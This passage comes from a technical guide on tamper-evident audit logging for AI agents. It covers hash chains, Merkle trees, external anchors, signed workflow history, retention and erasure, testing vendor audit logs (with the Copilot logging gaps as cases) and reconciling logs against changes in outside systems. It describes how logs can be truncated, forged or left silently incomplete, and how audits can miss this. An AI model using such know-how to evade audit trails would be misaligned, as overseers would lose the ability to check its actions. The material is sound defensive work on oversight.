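An anchor is a copy of the log's latest digest or root, kept where the operator can't change it. In 1991, Haber and Stornetta proposed a timestamping service that links each document's digest to earlier ones, so that even the service can't easily insert a backdated document. Crosby and Wallach describe publishing a root in a newspaper at regular intervals. An auditor, a commercial timestamping authority or a public blockchain can also hold anchors.

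An anchor shows that the entries existed by a certain time, but not that the harness wrote them when the events happened. A company could write Monday's approvals on Friday and anchor them that evening. More frequent anchors shorten the time in which it can do this. R7 was paid at 14:05 and perhaps approved only afterwards. An anchor from 14:10 that covered the payment but no approval would stop the company from later inserting an approval entry before the payment.

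Entries after the last anchor are unprotected. Suppose a log has 5,600 entries and its last anchor covers the first 5,000. If the operator deletes the last 600, the remaining chain still verifies, its final digest matches the anchor, and nothing in the file shows that entries are missing. The operator could also replace those 600 with different entries. Anchoring every 100 entries would leave fewer than 100 exposed, provided the anchors are made on schedule. A reader should therefore check when the last anchor was due as well as whether it matches.

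Logs can also anchor each other. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, two machines exchange their current chain digests and record them, so a log that is later rewritten will no longer match the digest recorded in the other. A refund harness could similarly put its latest digest in a reference field of each payment request. The payment service would then hold an anchor for every refund without running special software, but the anchor would help only if the service kept the field and disclosed it.

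The table assumes an attacker who can rewrite the stored log and recompute anything that doesn't require a secret.

| Method | Editing | Deletion from the middle | Reordering | Cutting off the end | Different logs for different readers | What the reader must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digest beside each entry | No | No | No | No | No | Everyone who can write to the log |
| Hash chain alone | No | No | No | No | No | Everyone who can write to the log |
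| Forward-secure MACs on a chain | Yes, before the break-in | Yes, before the break-in | Yes, before the break-in | With a closing entry or a protected running MAC | No | The logging machine until the break-in, and whoever holds the first key |
| Signatures on a chain | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only if readers compare signed digests | Whoever holds the private key |
| Merkle tree with audited roots | Yes | Yes | Yes | Back to the last audited root | Yes, if auditors compare roots | At least one honest auditor |
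| Chain or tree with outside anchors | Up to the anchor | Up to the anchor | Up to the anchor | Up to the anchor | Yes, if readers check the same anchors | The anchor's keeper |

### Nitro: signing without losing the log

Nitro records system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system, such as to open a file or start a process. Many loggers queue these records before writing them, and an intruder who gains control quickly can alter the queue. Nitro avoids this by signing each record inside the Linux kernel as the call happens. Each processor core has its own key, so the cores don't have to wait for one another.

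Zhao and colleagues ran seven heavy workloads on a 36-core virtual machine and measured the share of log data that each system dropped.

| System | Tamper-evident | Data lost across the seven workloads |
|---|---|---|
| eAudit | No | 0–4.94% |
| eAudit with Nitro's cryptography added | Yes | 9.75–52.11% |
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 30.92–98.03% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0–2.17% |

In the second row, the most useful for a builder, adding cryptography to a good logger made it lose up to half its data. Nitro avoided this because its designers built the signing and buffering together. A refund agent produces far fewer events than these workloads, so losses on this scale are unlikely, but adding signing to an existing log is still a reason to repeat the load test. Nitro signs records before buffering them, so even a small loss should make the final check fail, and an auditor would then have to work out whether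 overload or tampering caused the failure.

A variant, Nitro-R, saves space by dropping repeated records before signing. It treats two calls as duplicates if they have the same process, name and arguments and occur within about a second of each other. That is a poor rule for payments, where a quick repeat may be what the auditor is looking for. Zhao and colleagues recommend the full version for financial systems.

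Nitro's log of system calls can give an auditor a second account of what the harness's machine did, but it doesn't identify the manager who approved R8. Nitro also needs a separate trusted machine to check the log, and it can't stop an intruder from erasing the disk.

### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder for agents that combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and blockchain anchors. Each entry has fields for the proposed action, policy check, human approval, execution, effects, sources, code versions and delegation. The recorder groups entries into batches of, for example, 100. It computes a Merkle root for each batch, links it to the previous root and puts only the linked root on the blockchain.

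To test the recorder, they tampered with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions, including the last two.

| Attack | Chain only | With Merkle batches | With anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit one entry | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Delete one entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Show a different version | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the last entry because no later entry depended on it. The 90% figure is generous because the simulated attacker didn't recompute the later digests. The Merkle result is also favourable because the log's 10,000 entries divided evenly into batches of 100, so the recorder had already sealed the last entry. In a log of 10,050 entries, the last 50 would still be unsealed. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting whether entries were cut from the end of the log after a break-in requires a copy on another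 machine.

The full recorder took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event, compared with 20.3 for plain logging, and stored 512 bytes instead of 272. Sealing a batch and preparing its anchor took about 30 milliseconds. These delays are negligible next to a payment call. Most of the events were synthetic, but replaying 38 events from real SWE-agent runs gave a similar pattern.

Anchoring costs depend on batch size. Using measured transaction sizes and assumed fees, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate these costs for 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum:

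| Entries per anchor | Cost | Longest unanchored stretch at one event per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $22.95 | 10 seconds |
| 100 | $2.30 | 100 seconds |
| 1,000 | $0.23 | About 17 minutes |

Anchoring directly on Ethereum would cost about $6,885 with 100 entries per anchor.

Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage enough for internal audits. They say a timestamping authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain when both sides have agreed on one. A blockchain has the advantage in disputes between organisations that never agreed on whom to trust. They argue this from the designs and didn't test the alternatives. In every case, the parties still need access to the log entries, because an anchored root can't restore a deleted log.

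### Signed history in Dapr

Version 1.18 of Dapr, an open-source runtime for distributed applications, added tamper detection for workflow history. The feature is a preview and is off by default, according to *Workflow history signing* (Dapr, 2026). After each step, Dapr hashes the new events as a batch, links the result to the previous signature, signs it and saves everything in one transaction. It checks the whole chain each time it loads the workflow.

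Signing the history affects execution as well as auditing. If someone edits the history of a running workflow to show R4 as unpaid, Dapr marks the workflow as failed instead of paying again, and keeps the altered history for investigators. Dapr also rejects any tool result that doesn't correspond to a task in the signed history, so someone with database access can't insert a false "payment succeeded" reply.

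Dapr keeps the events, signatures and event count in the same database. Someone who removed the last batch and its signature, then lowered the count to match, would leave a shorter history that appears to pass all the checks Dapr lists. Restoring an old backup could have the same result. If the missing batch recorded R4's payment, the workflow might pay R4 again. A builder should test this case and keep the latest signature outside that database.

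Dapr's root certificate lasts one year by default. If the operator replaces it with one that uses a new key, Dapr can no longer verify older histories, and running workflows with those histories fail. Dapr therefore recommends renewing the certificate with the same key. Dapr also will not load existing unsigned workflows once signing is switched on, so the operator has to let them finish first.

### What write-once storage adds

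Cryptography can reveal that a log entry was deleted but can't restore it. Schneier and Kelsey note that preventing deletion takes hardware that can't overwrite its contents, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. Cloud services offer a software lock that blocks changes and deletions until a set date.

In the earlier example, write-once storage would keep entries 5,001 to 5,600 even though no anchor covered them. It protects an entry only once the entry reaches it, so any delay before the write leaves time to change the entry. Some systems send every event to separate hardware before letting the program continue. Zhao and colleagues consider this too slow for busy computers, but an agent that issues two refunds a minute can easily wait.

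The operator still decides which events to send, how long the lock lasts, who can change its settings and which archive to show an auditor. An operator could fill a second write-once archive with a more favorable account and present that one. Many products also enforce the write-once rule in software on ordinary disks, so an insider with physical access may be able to bypass it. An auditor should ask for the lock's settings and their change history, and compare the archive's latest digest with an outside anchor.

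### Retention periods that don't match

Records of the same run may expire at different times. Suppose the model's vendor keeps prompts for 30 days, the harness checkpoints for 90 days, the archive entries for six months (the EU minimum for high-risk systems) and the payment service its rows for seven years. A customer disputes R8 after 120 days. The archive still has the approval and the amount, but if it stored only a digest of the prompt, nobody can read what the model was told. After eight months, the payment row still contains the approval number, but the archive entry it refers to has expired.

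Ojewale and colleagues point out that no single organisation controls the whole life of a language model system, so an audit trail has to work with partial information. A company that uses a vendor's model usually can't extend the vendor's retention period, but it can copy the necessary prompts and replies into its own archive before they expire. The builder should work out the latest date on which someone could dispute a refund and keep every field needed for the verdict at least until then.

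Planned deletion can look like tampering. If the archive removes entries 1 to 1,000 when they expire, the remaining chain has no starting point. The operator should keep h(1,000), confirm that an earlier anchor covers it, and add an entry recording the deleted range, the retention rule, and the person or program responsible.

Crosby and Wallach describe a tree-structured log that lets an operator prove a deletion followed the rules. Each entry carries a label, and each higher node combines the labels below it. A refund log could label each entry with its expiry date and give each node the latest date beneath it. If the operator deletes a whole branch, the branch's digest and date remain. An auditor can then verify that everything in the branch had expired, without seeing the deleted entries. The auditor still has to trust that whoever submitted each entry gave it the right date.

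### Erasing personal data from an append-only log

A customer may have a legal right to have personal data erased before the log expires. Deleting the entry that contains the data breaks a hash chain computed over the entry's full text, and a write-once lock may not allow deletion at all. The builder has to plan for this before writing the first entry.

One solution is to keep personal data in a separate store and put only its digest in the chain. The operator can then delete R8's name and account number, and the chain still verifies. The digest shows that an entry existed at that position. If the customer kept a copy of the original data, the digest can also show that the copy is genuine, but nobody can check the payee if no copy survives.

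Someone can guess an account number from its plain digest, so the operator should add a long random value to the data before hashing it, store that value with the personal data, and delete both together. Fields that an examiner will need later, such as the approval number and the amount, should have their own digests or stay readable, so that erasing a name doesn't erase the whole record of the refund.

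Another solution is to encrypt the data and destroy the key. This works even in write-once storage and in backups that the operator can't edit, but only if no copy of the key survives and nobody can recompute it. Agent Flight Recorder, for example, computes each entry's key from a batch key, so deleting the entry's key achieves nothing while the batch key exists. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore require the operator to destroy or replace the batch key. But their published formula computes the batch key from a master secret, so anyone with that secret could regenerate both keys.

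Destroying a batch key can also erase too much. In a batch of 100 entries, fulfilling one customer's deletion request could make the other 99 unreadable unless the operator saves their keys separately first. Using a random key for each customer avoids both problems. The operator keeps these keys in a separate table with short-lived backups and deletes a customer's row when that customer's data must be erased.

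Agent Flight Recorder leaves the tool name, time and recorder's identity unencrypted, so they remain readable after the key is destroyed, and together they may be enough to identify a customer. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies European data protection law, because compliance depends on the jurisdiction, the remaining data and the retention policy. Erasure also has to cover the vendor's stored prompts, the harness's checkpoints and any exported copies, because destroying the archive's key doesn't affect readable data stored elsewhere.

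## Testing a product's audit log with known actions

The vendor of an agent product decides which actions the product logs, and the customer usually can't read the logging code. Signing the log or keeping it in write-once storage doesn't help if the product never wrote the entry. But the customer can test the log by performing a known action, noting the time, and looking for the matching entry.

### Running the test

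1. Copy the vendor's list of logged events, including the fields each entry should contain and any stated exclusions. Date the copy, because vendors revise these pages.
2. Set up a test account and a test agent that match the real ones in licence, channel and settings.
3. Perform each action separately, a few minutes apart. Write down the time, the account, and the old and new values. Include one action that has left an entry before, to tell a missing event from a log that has stopped altogether.
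4. Wait out the vendor's stated delay. For Microsoft's audit log, Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, allowed 24 hours.
5. Search by account and time instead of by event name, and export the results.
6. Compare every field with the notes, then look for entries that match no action.
7. Repeat after each release, and at least monthly for a cloud service that changes without notice.

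A search by event name can miss an entry that exists. In *Copilot Studio Auditing*, a customer posting as sachinajjaplar (2026) reports changing an agent's authentication settings in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. The log recorded this as a change of icon. An auditor searching for authentication changes would have found nothing, and one who saw the icon entry would probably have ignored it. This is one person's test, but anyone with a test account can repeat it.

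Counting entries isn't enough either. Microsoft warns that a single action in Copilot Studio can trigger several events, so extra entries from one action can hide a missing entry from another. Testers also need to check what each entry contains, because Microsoft marks only one of the common fields, the organisation's identifier, as mandatory. An entry can therefore meet the specification without a time, a user or an operation.

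The test agent has to resemble the real one because exclusions can depend on small details. Copilot Studio's audit log leaves out activity on some channels and by users without a Microsoft 365 licence. Microsoft also collects telemetry from Copilot Studio agents for its Agent 365 management service, but not from agents with names longer than 42 characters. A test on an agent called "refund-test" would therefore not reveal that telemetry is missing for an agent called "customer-refunds-and-replacements-north-america".

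Some apparent gaps come from the customer's own settings. *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer* (Bertram, 2026) describes a test that starts with one harmless prompt and then checks whether auditing is on, whether a policy keeps the text, whether the investigator may read it, and whether Microsoft documents the gap as normal. The display can also cause apparent gaps. In January 2026, agent sessions disappeared from a GitHub page for administrators but remained in the audit log (GitHub, 2026), so it is worth checking an export as well as the screen.

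### How many repetitions

One successful test shows that the product can log an event, but not that it always does. Suppose each action leaves an entry with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n actions all leave entries is pⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs pⁿ ≤ 0.05, or

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln p.

| Share of actions that leave no entry | Repetitions needed |
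|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

If the log records 29 test actions in a row, that is good evidence that the product misses fewer than about one action in ten, but it doesn't rule out a miss rate of one in a hundred. Microsoft lists 21 administrative events for Copilot Studio, so testing each 29 times takes 609 actions. A customer without a script can start with the events that matter most, such as changes to permissions and to logging itself.

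The calculation is optimistic if failures come in clusters. A fault in one region or software version may affect every test one day and none the next, so 29 actions in an afternoon can provide little more evidence than one. Spreading them over several days and accounts helps. Repeating the same request also can't reveal faults that occur only with other kinds of request, so the tester has to vary the requests, file types and applications as well.

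### Microsoft 365 Copilot: entries without the file

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's own documents. By July 2025, Microsoft had documented that Copilot's audit entries identified the files it accessed to produce a response. On 4 July, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio was testing a feature that relied on those entries and noticed that some didn't identify a file Copilot had read and used in its answer.

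In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman explains that this could happen by chance and could affect any file, including files the user had never opened through Copilot. The flaw removed the evidence that a file had been read, but it didn't give anyone access to new files, because Copilot can read only what the signed-in user can. A company investigating whether a departing employee had gone through its client files could have searched the log and found nothing.

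Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft immediately. By 10 July, Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft's case page still showed that staff were trying to reproduce the flaw. On 2 August, Microsoft told Korman that it would release a full fix on 17 August and that Korman could publish on 18 August.

The flaw existed by August 2024, when Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, described it at the Black Hat security conference, according to heise online's *AI assistant*. Customers therefore can't treat July and August 2025 as the whole affected period. No published source gives a start date.

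Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and decided not to notify customers or issue a CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track a vulnerability. Its reasons for not issuing a CVE number are known only from Korman's quotations. Microsoft first wrote that it issues these numbers when customers need to take action, whereas this fix would reach Copilot automatically. When Korman pointed out that this contradicted Microsoft's published policy, Microsoft answered that the flaw was "important", not "critical". Korman accepts that this answer is consistent with the policy but considers the rule a bad one. Korman reports no separate reason for not notifying customers, only that Microsoft said on 14 August that it had no plans to notify them.

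Customers needed to know which period of the audit log was unreliable, so that nobody would later cite the absence of an entry as evidence that an employee hadn't read a file. The software update doesn't restore the missing file names, so the argument that customers had nothing to do is much weaker here than for a flaw that an update fully repairs.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes a test, run after the fix, of the kind of request that had exposed the flaw. The audit entry listed the files. This independent check is useful, but it was a single request, so it had a 50% chance of missing a fault that affected half of such requests.

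### Copilot Studio: four missing events, then two

Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, found the second gap in August 2025 while researching phishing. Knowles and colleagues created an agent in Copilot Studio, performed administrative actions and compared the log with Microsoft's list. After 30 minutes, the log contained only two kinds of Copilot Studio entry, one for creating the agent and one for general calls to the service. No entries for the other actions had appeared after 24 hours.

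The log omitted four documented events: changing an agent's authentication, changing its conversation logging, sharing it with other users, and publishing a new version. These are among the most important entries in the log because the settings determine who can use an agent and whether its conversations are recorded. Anyone with permission to edit an agent could have changed these settings without creating the documented entry.

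Datadog reported the problem on 2 September. Microsoft reproduced it within two weeks and rated it "important", and on 15 October Datadog confirmed that all four events were reaching the log. In November, Microsoft replied that a fifth event Datadog had reported was working as intended, and changed the documentation to match. A customer who hadn't kept the earlier page could no longer tell that the documentation had differed from the product's behavior.

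On 13 November, Datadog reported that the events for authentication and conversation logging were missing again. Microsoft planned another fix for 15 January 2026, but the next day Datadog found that one of the two events appeared only some of the time. On 2 March, Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. When Knowles published the findings on 10 March, both events were still unreliable.

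The successful check in October may not show that all four events were reliable. If the two events were already failing half the time, a single test of each would still have found both entries a quarter of the time. Knowles doesn't give the number of repetitions, so the later failures could be a new fault or an unfixed part of the old one.

Similarly, Microsoft's failure to reproduce the problem doesn't show that Datadog was wrong. An intermittent fault can depend on the customer's region, settings or software version, and Microsoft's engineers may have tested under conditions where it never occurred. It's also possible, though nobody has shown it, that Datadog's authentication changes were logged as icon entries, as in the forum user's test that February. A search for the documented name would then have missed them.

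Knowles recommends searching for both events to detect suspicious changes. An entry is still worth investigating, but as long as the events are unreliable, an empty result isn't evidence that nobody changed the settings. A search can also come back empty because it uses the wrong event name. Microsoft's list calls the conversation-logging event `BotAppInsightsUpdate`, while Knowles's search adds the prefix `BotUpdateOperation-`.

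### An intact log with missing events

In both products, customers could search the log normally and nobody had altered it, but the software did not record some of the information that the documentation described. Unlike telemetry lost on its way to the archive, these omissions leave no gap in the sequence numbers.

Neither log contained any sign of the fault. Korman and Datadog noticed it because they knew which actions they had just taken. A customer who had only read the documentation and confirmed that the log was on would have had no reason to doubt the log.

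### Other omissions and errors

Some vendors document what their logs leave out. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* stated that activity in Cowork, an agent for office tasks, didn't appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, through which customers retrieve records of their staff's Claude use. Anthropic advised customers who needed audit trails not to use Cowork for regulated work. Its *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* later announced a beta that added both products to the API, except for sessions run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms.

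By November 2026, Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* confirmed that the Compliance API captured Cowork sessions, but the API returned only the most recent 30 days. A customer who tests the API every quarter could therefore find the latest test session and still have lost two months of real ones. To avoid this loss, the customer has to export the sessions at least every 30 days.

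OpenAI's browser, Atlas, includes an agent that can act on web pages. As of July 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* stated that Atlas sent nothing to OpenAI's Compliance API and advised against using the browser with regulated or confidential data. GitHub's audit log records agent activity on the GitHub website but not the prompts developers send from their own computers. A preview feature described in GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) partly fills this gap by sending prompts, responses and tool calls to a customer's own log store, but administrators have to switch it on.

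These omissions are less harmful than the Microsoft gaps because a customer can read about them in advance and avoid the product or add another log. Customers get no such warning about an incorrect value. Until July 2026, GitHub's usage reports showed 0 lines of code suggested by its command-line agent, whatever the agent had done, according to GitHub's *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports* (2026). These reports are usage statistics, not an audit log, but a manager could easily have mistaken the zero for a real measurement. A test with one known suggestion would have exposed the error.

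Microsoft's audit log also attributed an automated change to a person. In late 2025, Microsoft added a default data-protection policy for Copilot to customers' accounts, and some audit entries listed a Microsoft engineer's email address as the creator. In a notice reprinted in PUPUWEB's *Prevent/Fix Audit log property generated from Default Data Loss Prevention Policy* (2025), Microsoft said that no engineer had accessed customers' data and promised a fix by the end of January 2026. Microsoft notified customers about the wrong name on this harmless change, but not about the missing file names.

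### What Copilot's entries contain now

According to Microsoft's documentation from February 2026, an audit entry for a Copilot conversation covers the following:

| What an examiner wants to know | What the entry contains |
|---|---|
| Who used Copilot, when and where | The user, time and host application |
| Which files or messages Copilot accessed | Name, identifier, location and sensitivity label |
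| What it did with them | The action, such as read or modify, and whether it succeeded |
| Which agent and model answered | Agent name and version, model name and version |
| Whether it used the web | A marker for Bing web search |
| What the user asked and Copilot answered | Message identifiers only |

The text of a conversation is stored outside the audit log. For agents built in Copilot Studio, the audit entry contains an identifier for the transcript, and a separate Microsoft tool tries to retrieve the text. An administrator can set the text's retention period to zero days, leaving an entry that shows a conversation took place but not what anyone said.

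Because of these limits, finding the refund agent's log entry for the conversation in which a clerk requested R8 is only the first step. The tester also has to open the transcript, confirm that it shows the $250 request, and check that the transcript will still be available when a customer might dispute the refund.

### Recovering an affected period

Other logs may contain part of what is missing, but they rarely replace the lost entry. For example, SharePoint's record of who opened each file doesn't fill the Microsoft 365 Copilot gap because, as Pistachio explains, a read through Copilot produces a Copilot entry instead of the usual file-access entry.

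Copies of Copilot conversations in users' mailboxes are more promising. An examiner may recognise a contract from Copilot's summary of it. After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros found a list of the consulted files in these copies too, but concluded that Microsoft had apparently changed their format. Older copies may therefore lack the list. Microsoft later blocked one way of retrieving the copies, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Blocks Graph Access to Non-IPM Folders* recommends an interface called aiInteractionHistory instead.

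For Copilot Studio, Knowles suggests three sources: sign-ins to the tool, entries for created and deleted agents, and general records of calls to Microsoft's services. Sayali-MSFT (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's forum, describes another source, a table of conversation transcripts.

| Surviving record | What it can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox copy of a Copilot conversation | What the user asked and Copilot answered | Possibly which file Copilot read |
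| Sign-ins to Copilot Studio | Who used the tool, and when | Whether they changed an agent |
| Entries for created and deleted agents | When an agent appeared or disappeared | Changes to its settings in between |
| Calls to Microsoft's services | That an account was active | Which setting changed, and its old value |
| Copilot Studio transcripts | Conversations in web and test chat | Conversations in Teams or Microsoft 365 Copilot |

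The customer can also compare each agent's current settings with a saved earlier version. A difference shows that someone changed the agent, and sign-in records may narrow down who. If the settings match, someone may still have changed them and then reverted them.

These records also expire. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* gives the retention period as up to 180 days, or up to 365 with Microsoft's more expensive E5 licence. When Knowles's article appeared on 10 March 2026, customers on the shorter period had already lost entries from before 11 September 2025, including the first two weeks of the known gap. Even on the longer period, the last entries from the original gap expired in early October 2026. A customer who learns of a gap should immediately export every neighbouring log covering it, before working out which are useful.

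Examiners can use more neighbouring logs to investigate future gaps. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) reports that each agent managed through Agent 365 now has its own directory identity with sign-in logs, so an examiner can separate the agent's activity from its users'. The customer must have the right licence and start collecting these logs before a gap occurs.

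## Comparing the log with what changed in the outside systems

Testing a product with known actions shows how it logs those actions, but not whether the log is right about the refunds real customers received last month. To check that, an examiner has to get a list of what changed in the outside systems without relying on the harness, then look for changes missing from the log and logged changes missing from the list.

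*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) defines this check with two multisets, which count repeated items separately. D contains the changes observed between the start and end of a run. S contains the irreversible actions that the log records as executed successfully. The check reduces each item to a key made of the operation and its target, such as "pay, R4". The log passes if D = S, meaning every key appears the same number of times in both.

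EffectMatch, described earlier, compares changes before a database saves them. Dai and colleagues compare a harness's record with a separate ledger of messages and processes. Metere's check compares the log with effects that have already happened, so it can reveal a double payment but not prevent it.

### Four ways the lists can differ

The table follows the definitions in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (Metere, 2026).

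| Failure | Where the difference appears | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A change with no entry ("gate bypass") | In D only | Someone with the agent's credential pays R11 directly |
| An entry with no change ("audit forgery") | In S only | The log records R12 as paid, but the service has no payment |
| A partial change logged as failed | In D only, because S leaves out failed actions | The service pays R13, the tool crashes before sending the receipt, and the harness logs a failure |
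| A change to the wrong target | One item in each | A manager approves R14, the harness pays R15, and the log records R14 |

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* explains the third failure differently. In its version, the harness logs an approved action as done although the outside call silently did nothing. This puts the extra item in S instead of D, so the failure looks like a forged entry instead of a bypass. Both versions can happen. When D contains a payment with no successful entry, the examiner should look for a failed entry with the same key. If there is one, the harness probably made the call, and the payment went through even though the harness logged a failure.

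Metere's program labels a mismatch "bypass" if only D has extra items, "forgery" if only S does, and "wrong target" if both do. Because it uses only this pattern, it would also report "wrong target" for one lost entry and one unrelated false entry.

### Reconciling the ten refunds

In the ten-refund run, D comes from the payment service and has 11 items, R1 to R10 with R4 twice. S comes from the archive and has 9 items, R1 to R8 and R10. Subtracting the counts for each key gives

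D − S = {R4, R9} and S − D = ∅.

The duplicate appears only because D is a multiset. An ordinary set would hold R4 once, and the check would report only R9.

Metere's program would label both items as bypasses of the approval gate. A security team that believed the label might start looking for a stolen credential. In fact, a manager approved R9, the harness paid it in the normal way, and the log entry then got lost. R4 is a duplicate of an approved payment. The check gives the examiner two refunds to investigate, and the explanation has to come from the other layers:

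| Refund | Approvals | Marked complete by the harness | Payments (D) | Archive entries (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| R9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each of the other eight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

R4 has two payments for one approval, and R9 lacks only its archive entry.

Some payment services block certain duplicates. Stripe doesn't let refunds exceed the original charge, so a second $60 refund for R4 would go through only if the customer had paid at least $120.

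In a different run, the service pays R4 twice and never pays R9, while the archive has one entry for each of the ten refunds. Both lists have ten items, and if R4 and R9 were both for $60, the total amounts match too, so comparing totals doesn't reveal the error. The two-way check gives D − S = {R4} and S − D = {R9}, with the label "wrong target". That label is correct if the harness sent R9's payment with R4's order number, but a crash could also have repeated R4 while a separate failure stopped R9. Either way, one customer was overpaid by $60 and another is still owed $60.

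The check finds this only if the key identifies the individual refund. If the builder uses the payment service's address as the target, all ten payments have the same key, D equals S, and the check only compares totals. The approval number is a much better target, and it also makes a good idempotency key.

### The OpenClaw comparison

Metere tested the check in 27,000 simulated runs in which agents changed files. It flagged all 21,600 runs with a deliberate fault and none of the 5,400 clean ones. This is good evidence that the code compares the lists correctly, but a different result was unlikely because each fault made D and S unequal by definition and the simulation could observe every file.

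Metere (2026) describes enclawed, a modified version of the open-source assistant OpenClaw that adds a hash-chained log and several filters. Both programs were tested on 1,600 samples, half of them normal and half faulty, spread evenly over the four failures. Enclawed caught every faulty sample and raised no false alarms, while OpenClaw caught none of the faulty samples.

These figures are weak evidence for the two-way check, which decided only the "forgery" samples, a quarter of the total. For the rest, enclawed searched messages for suspicious text. A "wrong target" sample, for instance, was a message containing an email address and a phone number, and Metere generated such samples from the same patterns that the filters look for. In the forgery samples, the test program added a false log entry and left the matching item out of its own list of changes, so nobody had to observe an outside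 system.

OpenClaw could not have scored above 0, because it had no such log to check and no filters. It also ran in a mode that stopped each message before the network, so its messages changed nothing in outside systems. Metere wrote both the modified version and the test, and a commercial product builds on the modified version. The result shows only that a program without a log can't be reconciled with outside systems, which was clear without an experiment.

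OpenClaw has since added a log, which according to its *Audit history* records agent runs and tool actions by default, but never a tool's arguments. An examiner could count the calls to a refund tool but couldn't tell which refunds they were for, so the two-way check still wouldn't work on payments. OpenClaw also warns that "absence of a row proves nothing", because a full queue or a crash can lose entries.

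### Errors that leave the lists equal

Some serious errors don't make D and S differ. Metere acknowledges that an agent can read confidential data and pass it on through a route that neither list covers. This changes nothing in the systems under examination, so comparing D and S doesn't reveal the leak.

An action can also reach the right target with the wrong content. If a manager approves $40 for R3 and the agent pays $400, both lists contain "pay, R3", so they match. Adding the amount and payee to the key helps only if the log holds the approved values. If it holds the values the harness sent, both lists contain $400, and the examiner has to compare the payment with the approval itself.

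Keys that include amounts also need consistent units. Stripe's *The Refund object* gives amounts in the smallest currency unit, so $40 is 4000. Stripe's *Balance report* gives them in dollars, after any currency conversion, with a separate column for the amount the customer saw. Comparing the raw numbers would produce a mismatch for every refund.

The check does not compare order or timing. R7, the $400 refund that a supervisor may have approved only after the payment, passes because it appears once in each list.

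Other people's changes can cause false alarms or hide real errors. If a clerk pays R11 by hand during the run, D gains an item that the agent did not cause. A worse case is when the harness logs R9 as paid although the call did nothing, and a clerk later notices that R9 is unpaid and pays it by hand. Both lists then contain R9 once, so comparing them does not reveal the false entry. If the agent has its own credential, an examiner can separate its changes from the clerk's.

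### Where to get the list of changes

The harness shouldn't supply the list of changes to the outside systems. In enclawed, a guard checks network requests, but Metere warns that it misses requests from separate programs the agent starts. A list built from such a guard would omit any changes made through those requests.

**Database change capture** suits systems the company runs itself. PostgreSQL can convert its write-ahead log, which records changes to its storage, into a stream of changes to table rows. *Logical Decoding Concepts* explains that the database can also export a snapshot of its state at the exact point where the stream begins, so the examiner has a known starting point.

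The stream normally contains each change once, but after a crash PostgreSQL may send recent changes again. An examiner who counted the repeats would count some refunds twice. The program reading the stream should save the position of the last change it processed and skip changes it has already handled. It also has to be kept running, because PostgreSQL keeps old data until the program has read it, which uses up storage and in extreme cases can make the database shut down.

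**Provider statements** cover payments. Stripe's itemised balance report lists every transaction that affected the balance and can include custom fields that the harness attached to each refund. If the harness puts the approval number in one of these fields, the examiner can match the report to the log directly. The original charge's identifier is not enough, since one charge can have several partial refunds.

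The examiner should group the report's rows by refund, because a failed refund leaves two transactions, the original and one that reverses it. The list should also include disputes, because some bank debits can produce a second credit that a list of refunds alone would miss.

**Before-and-after snapshots** are the fallback for systems that don't keep a list of changes. Metere's proposed test for agents working on files compares digests of each file taken before and after the run. Snapshots are poor at finding duplicates, because an order marked "refunded" twice looks the same as one marked once. They also miss any change reversed before the second snapshot.

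### When to run the check

Metere's design runs a check between rounds of a session for skills that have passed testing, and stops the session if the check fails. This is practical for local files, but a payment provider's data can take longer to appear. Activity takes about three hours to become available in Sigma, Stripe's query tool, and an agent making two refunds a minute would make 360 in that time.

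For faster warning, a program outside the harness can listen for the event that Stripe sends whenever a refund is created. If a second event arrived with R4's approval number, the program would raise an alarm soon after the duplicate. The program may miss events, so the builder should still compare the full itemised list with the log every day.

Some refunds will be unfinished whenever the check runs. If the archive stores an entry at 23:59 and the payment appears in the provider's list at 00:01, comparing one day at a time would report an entry with no change on the first day and a change with no entry on the next. It is better to match by approval number regardless of date, carry unmatched items forward, and report a mismatch only after the longest normal delay, perhaps six hours if the provider's data takes three. Each report should give the number of items carried forward and the age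 of the oldest, because otherwise a real mismatch could be carried forward indefinitely.

Entries with an unknown outcome belong in the same group. When a crash leaves it unclear whether a message went out, OpenClaw records the result as unknown. Counting it as a success could make the entry look forged if the message never went out, and counting it as a failure could make a message that did go out look like a bypass.

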